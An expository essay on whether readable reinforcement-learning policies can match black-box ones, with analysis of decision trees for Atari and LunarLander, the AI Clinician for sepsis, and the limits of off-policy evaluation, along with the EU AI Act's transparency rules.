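In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities. Qian and colleagues trace one decision through three tests in their PPO tree. The craft's vertical speed of −0.58 is below −0.05, its rotation is below 0.02, and its vertical speed is also below −0.1, so the agent fires the main engine. A reader can explain that the agent brakes because the craft is falling fast, predict what would change the decision, and object if a test looks wrong.

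The Atari trees test features that a neural network computes from the screen. At the corresponding point in the MsPacman tree, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn such paths into plain explanations. For this path, the generated explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold and the other two features fell below theirs. This restates the comparisons in a sentence without mentioning ghosts, pellets or walls.

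The Atari trees match their networks' return but use features that nobody can interpret, while the LunarLander trees use features that anyone can interpret, but even the best of them loses 18 percent of the return. Only the logistic regression for PPO in LunarLander combines named features with nearly all of the return, keeping 99.1 percent. It consists of four weighted sums with 36 numbers in total. In one state it gives the left engine a probability of 0.38, the right engine 0.31 and the main engine 0.28, so a reader can also see that the decision was close. This is probably the paper's best candidate for a policy that performs well and that people can understand, but the researchers tested people on the MsPacman tree instead.

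### The MsPacman questionnaire

Fifty people each answered four questions about which action the tree would choose, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues present the answers, the time taken and the ratings in charts, but their text gives neither an average accuracy nor a statistical test.

The questions consist of numbers. One of them reads "Feature 2 = 6909.615, Feature 4 = 2007.798, Feature 12 = 15111.683". These values don't fit the MsPacman tree in the same paper. That tree begins with feature 13, which the questions leave out, and its thresholds are between about 1 and 20. They do fit the tree that Qian and Zhao printed in the earlier version, where the thresholds are in the thousands. The second question works like this on the older tree:

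| Test | Value in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? | 6,892.513 | yes |
| Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? | 765.015 | yes |
| Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? | 6,187.522 | yes, so action 7 |

To get this right, a participant has to compare three pairs of numbers and follow the branches, but doesn't need to know that the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man. The task checks whether people can read a tree diagram, and it meets Lipton's standard for simulating a single decision, but it covers only prediction, one of the four things that studies measure. A participant could explain why the agent chose action 7 only by repeating the comparisons, and couldn't tell whether the choice was a mistake, because nobody knows what feature 12 stands for.

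A high accuracy would also be hard to generalize, because all the answers concern one tree. Fifty people answering four questions each give 200 answers, enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80 percent on this tree to within about 6 points if the answers are independent. But no group worked with anything else, so the results can't show that people understand the tree better than a network.

The trust ratings have the same problem. The method section describes a task in which people watch clips of the network and of the readable policy and rate both, but the list of measures includes only one rating, for the tree. The paper concludes that ReShap performs comparably to the networks "while preserving human comprehensibility and trust", but a rating of the tree alone can't show that anything was preserved. Participants who have just compared a dozen numbers with thresholds also have little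 reason to trust or distrust how the agent plays.

### Which tree the participants read

If participants used the older tree, the returns in the new paper are for a different policy from the one they read. The older tree was also fitted to far less data, only 36 states. To choose these states, Qian and Zhao computed Shapley values for the recorded states and sorted the states into nine groups with similar values, one group for each possible action. For each of the 36 pairs of groups, they picked a state roughly halfway between the two and ran the network on it to get an action.

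According to Qian and Zhao, this tree slightly outperformed their PPO network. That would make it a fairly good test case, since people would have read a small tree that performed as well as the network. The study's 30 participants all had training in reinforcement learning, so even good results would be weak evidence about doctors or drivers. And if a tree fitted to 36 examples beat the network, the network may not have learned the game well.

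Even if participants did use the tree in the new paper, they probably didn't see the policy that researchers scored. Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels so that people can read them, but the returns and agreement figures come from the full trees. A full tree for this many states could easily have thousands of leaves. Silva and colleagues also substituted a more readable version when they hardened their soft trees, but they reported its return, and Qian and colleagues did not report one for the cut trees.

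Shortening the tree may make little difference in some places. One leaf of the short tree covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network chose action 7 in 75,899 of them. The short tree differs from the network in the other 242, or about 0.3 percent. Over 500 steps in states like these, that makes one or two different actions, which could be harmless or could steer the player into a ghost. Running the short tree for 100 episodes would show whether they matter, and would cost far less than recruiting 50 people.

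### A fairer comparison with a network

In Silva and colleagues' Cart Pole questionnaire, people had to trace a simplified network without hidden layers by hand. Few people would try to understand a deep network that way. Most would watch what it does, perhaps using a method that selects informative moments. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues that showed people a policy's actions in "critical states", where the choice of action matters most. This helped them tell which of two policies was better, and the method doesn't require a readable policy.

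The first round of the highway experiment comes close to such a condition, because participants had watched the car but hadn't yet seen its policy. Adding a group that answered both rounds without an explanation would have shown how much people learn from watching and practice alone, and so how much the tree adds.

Researchers could use the logistic regression for LunarLander, which matches a network's performance. One group would study the regression's 36 numbers, and another would watch the network land. Because the two policies sometimes choose different actions, one group could get easier questions. To avoid this, the researchers could ask only about states where both policies choose the same action, so that the correct answers are identical. They could also ask how much slower the craft would have to fall before the agent stopped braking.

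To test fault detection, the researchers could give both groups a policy with a planted mistake, such as firing the wrong side engine when the craft tilts sharply to the left. Readers could find the mistake in the weights, while viewers would have to see a landing in which the craft tilts that far. But the apartment experiments are a reason not to assume that the readers would do better.

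## Medical treatment, where performance is estimated and errors are costly

Researchers can usually measure how well a policy plays a game such as Pong by running it many times, since its mistakes harm no one. Trying an untested treatment policy on patients could harm them, so researchers estimate its return from the records of patients whose doctors made their own treatment decisions. Claims of equal performance are therefore hardest to check in medicine, where people also most often demand transparency.

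The standard example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure may fall dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40 percent of patients die in hospital once fluids alone can't maintain their blood pressure, and specialists still debate how to balance the two treatments. Reinforcement learning is meant for problems like this, in which a doctor adjusts both doses many times and learns only much later whether the patient survives.

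### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the best-known system of this kind. They set up the task as follows:

- **Data:** 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, summarized in four-hour blocks.
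- **States:** 750 groups of similar blocks, which a clustering algorithm found. The number of the group is the state.
- **Actions:** five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which make 25 combinations.
- **Reward:** +100 at the end if the patient was alive after 90 days, and −100 if not.

The researchers built a simulation of intensive care by counting how often each action had led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest return in it. They built 500 versions from different groupings of the data, chose the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. The median estimated return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones.

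About 16 percent of the patients in the second dataset died in hospital, and a value of 84.5 implies that the policy would reduce this to roughly 8 percent or less. That would be a remarkable reduction. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade.

The AI Clinician's policy is a table, not a neural network. Each of its 750 rows lists a pair of doses, so anyone can look up a decision. But a row labelled "state 517" stands for a region in a space of 48 variables, and a doctor can't tell what that region means, just as a reader of an Atari tree can't tell what feature 7 means. Its designers called the decisions clinically interpretable for a different reason. They trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict when the policy would give each drug, and found that the forests relied mainly on sensible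 clinical variables.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, object that a ranking of variables across all patients doesn't explain any single dose. They imagine a policy that copies the doctors but withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. A ranking could show that other illnesses affect this policy's decisions without showing that patients who have many of them lose treatment.

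### Estimating return from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from records of decisions made under another. The most common method is importance sampling. Researchers first estimate the doctors' own policy, π_doctor(a | s), from the records. They then give each patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) ÷ π_doctor(a | s)

estimated return = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ N

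Here a is the treatment the patient received at each step, G is the patient's return, and N is the number of patients. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and a patient received the treatment it recommends at both of two decisions. If doctors choose that treatment with probability 0.5 at the first decision and 0.25 at the second, the patient's weight is (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.25) = 8. Doctors would give this course of treatment to only one in eight similar patients, so this patient represents all eight. If the doctor had departed from the policy even once, one factor would be zero and the patient's return would not be counted.

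The estimate is right on average if there are enough records, but only if they contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Suppose doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse, but don't record how those patients looked. The drug will then appear to cause deaths. A larger database with the same gap makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

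Even with perfect records, the number of useful patients shrinks very fast as decisions accumulate. The table assumes 20,000 records with ten decisions each:

| Chance that a doctor takes the recommended action | Expected number of records that follow the policy throughout |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,974 |
| 0.6 | 121 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the last row, there is most likely no matching patient. If there is one, that patient's weight is about 169,000, and if the patient survived, the formula gives an estimated return of 847 on a scale that ends at 100. To keep the estimate between −100 and 100, researchers usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, a method called weighted importance sampling. But with only one matching patient, the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

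A useful warning sign is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them has a weight of 91 and the others have 1 each, the effective sample size falls to 1.2.

To address this problem, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation. It took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and split the remaining 1 percent among the other 24 actions, so no record had a weight of exactly zero. This helps less than it may seem to. If a doctor is equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative, choosing the alternative once still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than following the recommendation would.

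### What the critics found

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues described these difficulties in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Their paper is the field's main warning about these difficulties, and three of them also helped design the AI Clinician. The group trained their own sepsis policy on the same Boston database, also with 750 states, and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 patients.

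Only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for the whole group. At this database's mortality rate of 21 percent, an estimate from 25 patients has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so a policy that saved one patient in ten would be hard to distinguish from one that killed one in ten. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

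With one form of weighted importance sampling, the best policy appeared to be never to give fluids or vasopressors. The patients who match this policy received neither treatment, mostly because they weren't very ill, and they usually survive. Similarly, Jeter and colleagues point out that in most of the AI Clinician paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

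The group also tested the argument that a policy is good if mortality is lowest where doctors happened to follow it. A plot of mortality against the difference between the given and the recommended dose forms a U, with its lowest point at zero. But the researchers got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and the recommended doses were mostly small on the scale of the plot, so almost any policy looks good by this measure.

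When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 states and different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 states, they agreed on 14 percent. A doctor who hoped to learn medicine by studying one of these policies would find that running the same method again on the same data changed most of the recommendations.

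Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its description because they couldn't obtain the code. They used one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their version also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, about 40 compared with 15 to 20. They plotted its recommendations for one patient next to the patient's blood pressure. The policy recommended no treatment for several hours while the pressure was below the usual target of 65.

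This was a different set of patients and a different time scale, so the original system might not have made this mistake. Komorowski's team responded with further details of its method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). The episode still shows how people can find a fault without reading the policy. The critics compared the policy's behaviour with what any intensive-care doctor knows about low blood pressure, and found a problem that its high estimated return had not revealed.

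### A tree that stays close to the doctors

The commentary *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that learning from medical records will be most reliable for refining what doctors already do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) turns this advice into a method that also produces readable policies.

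One approach is to fit decision trees that predict which treatment doctors will choose. Each leaf holds a group of similar patients and the share who received each treatment. The simplest policy recommends the most common treatment in the leaf. A looser policy allows the three most common treatments, in their usual proportions, and leaves the choice to the doctor. A more ambitious policy picks whichever of those three had the best average outcome in that leaf.

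Matsson and colleagues compared these policies with four that they trained by reinforcement learning, using 11,482 sepsis patients. They repeated the analysis with 50 random divisions of the data. Survival again counts as +100 and death as −100, and each test set had about 2,300 patients:

| Policy | Estimated return | Middle half of the estimates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
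| Tree, most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64.1 |
| Tree, three most common | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 628.9 |
| Tree, best outcome of the three | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning | 86.0 | 80.3 to 92.3 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

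The policy that picks treatments at random has the highest estimate, with a predicted death rate of only 1 percent. This estimate is not credible because its effective sample size is 1.6.

In this table, the middle half of the deep Q-network's estimates includes the readable tree's 74.1, but it also includes most of the range in which the random policy falls. The records are not enough to distinguish the network from either the tree or chance. A report that the tree matches the network would be truthful, but the match mostly reflects uncertainty in the estimates, and a poorer dataset would produce more such matches.

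The tree's 2.5-point lead over the doctors is also uncertain, because with 64 effective patients the standard error of its return is about 8 points. Matsson and colleagues had better evidence in rheumatoid arthritis, where patients change treatment less often. Their most-common-treatment policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for reinforcement learning, and its estimates were clearly separate from those for current practice.

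Policies are easier to evaluate when they stay close to what the doctors did, and the table doesn't show that being readable also helps. The policy that picks the best outcome of three uses the same kind of tree as the one that picks the most common treatment, but its effective sample size is as low as those of the reinforcement-learning policies. A neural network could also stay close to the doctors. The recurrent network in the same study predicted their sepsis treatments slightly better than any of the trees, so a policy built from its most common predictions should also be possible to evaluate. Matsson and colleagues chose trees because doctors can inspect them, but they didn't test whether doctors understood them.

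### Claims and experiments from 2026

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) reports high treatment accuracy on two hospital databases, along with interpretable recommendations. If accuracy means agreement with doctors' actions, a policy could score well by repeating the doctors' mistakes.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes its reward from doctors' notes rather than from survival alone. Its policy was comparable to earlier ones on mortality and did better on measures of recovery. However, these results describe how outcomes varied with how closely doctors agreed with the policy. The analysis adjusts for differences between patients, unlike the simple U-shaped plots, but the paper still describes it as observational rather than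 causal.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do with the advice of a hybrid system. The system uses a neural network to turn a patient's history into a compact description, then looks up the most similar past patients. It uses those patients' outcomes to estimate the risk of death under twelve treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The comparison with past patients is easy to explain, but which patients count as similar depends on the network's descriptions.

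On 6,928 patients from outside the training data, the hybrid's estimated value was 2.97 points above the doctors', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.61. For those with abnormal values in several organ systems, however, the estimate was 2.98 points below the doctors'. This shortfall could be due to chance, but the difference between these patients and the others was statistically significant. The system therefore seemed to help least in the complicated cases where doctors most want advice.

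The researchers then gave six complicated cases to 228 critical-care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time without advice and 56.3 percent of the time with a single recommendation from the system, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They did much better than the advice they received, since following every recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8 percent of the time. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring dose that was better.

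Other physicians saw a list of options to consider or to avoid, which the researchers had expected to encourage independent thinking. They chose optimal treatments in 47.9 and 42.9 percent of cases, respectively. The experiment shows that a policy's estimated return can be a poor guide to the decisions of doctors who use it. It doesn't show whether a readable model would have helped, because all of the advice came from the same model. A readable policy and a black box with equal returns might lead to quite different treatment, and either might lead to the better treatment.

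### When a loss of return is worth accepting

Suppose that a readable policy is a little worse on average than a black box, but reviewers are more likely to find a serious fault in it before anyone uses it. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that a policy contains a serious fault
- L, the return that patients lose on average if a faulty policy goes into use
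- q, the extra chance that reviewers catch the fault because the policy is readable
- D, the return given up by choosing the readable policy

If reviewers would catch the fault in a black box with probability c, the expected loss from missed faults is p(1 − c)L. For the readable policy, it is p(1 − c − q)L. The difference is pqL, so readability pays if

pqL > D

If p = 0.05, L = 40 and D = 1, then pL is 2 and q must be greater than 0.5. On the scale from −100 to 100, ignoring discounting, a difference of 2 points equals one percentage point of mortality. D = 1 therefore means one additional death per 200 patients, and L = 40 means a fault that kills 20 more patients in every 100. If reviewers catch 30 percent of such faults in black boxes, they would have to catch more than 80 percent in readable policies, which is a lot to ask. If faults were four times as common, with p = 0.2, anything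 above 12.5 extra percentage points would be enough.

The benefit of readability also depends on how good the other checks are, because q can't be larger than 1 − c. If simulations and trials already catch 60 percent of serious faults, q is at most 0.4, and with the original numbers even a perfectly readable policy isn't worth the lost return. This bears on the disagreement between Rudin and London. The trials London asks for reduce what Rudin's readable models can add, so those models can add more where trials are impossible. If D is truly zero, any positive q is enough to justify choosing the readable policy.

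None of the sepsis studies measures p or L. Jeter and colleagues found what looks like a serious fault in one reconstructed policy, but one example isn't enough to estimate a rate, and nobody knows how many patients the fault would have harmed.

Researchers have measured D many times in games and simulators, but for sepsis they can only estimate it, and much too roughly. Estimating the return of even one policy with a standard error of 0.5 would take an effective sample of about 18,000 patients, and the most-common-treatment tree had an effective sample of only 64. An assumed D of 1 is therefore far smaller than the error in any available estimate.

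The case for readability depends on q, the quantity we know least about. None of these studies compared one group of doctors looking for a planted fault in a readable policy with another group looking for it in an equally good black box. The closest evidence is the apartment-price experiment, where seeing the weights made people worse at noticing large mistakes. If the same were true of doctors reviewing treatment policies, q would be negative, and a hospital that gave up return for readability would end up with both a lower return and a lower chance of catching faults.

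The formula leaves out faults that a doctor corrects at the bedside once the policy is in use. The physicians studied by Sivaraman and colleagues improved on poor advice without being able to read the model, so only corrections beyond these would count as a benefit of readability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires their operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organizations that use the system, such as hospitals. The provider must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able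 to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system.

The Act does not require a particular type of model, such as a decision tree or a linear rule. A provider may use a neural network if the hospital can interpret and oversee it well enough, and a decision tree with thousands of unnamed features would not automatically comply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers a list of uses that includes emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose vasopressor dose was based on such a device's recommendation would therefore not have this particular right.

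These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force, moving the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Under the 2024 text, medical devices belong to the second group.
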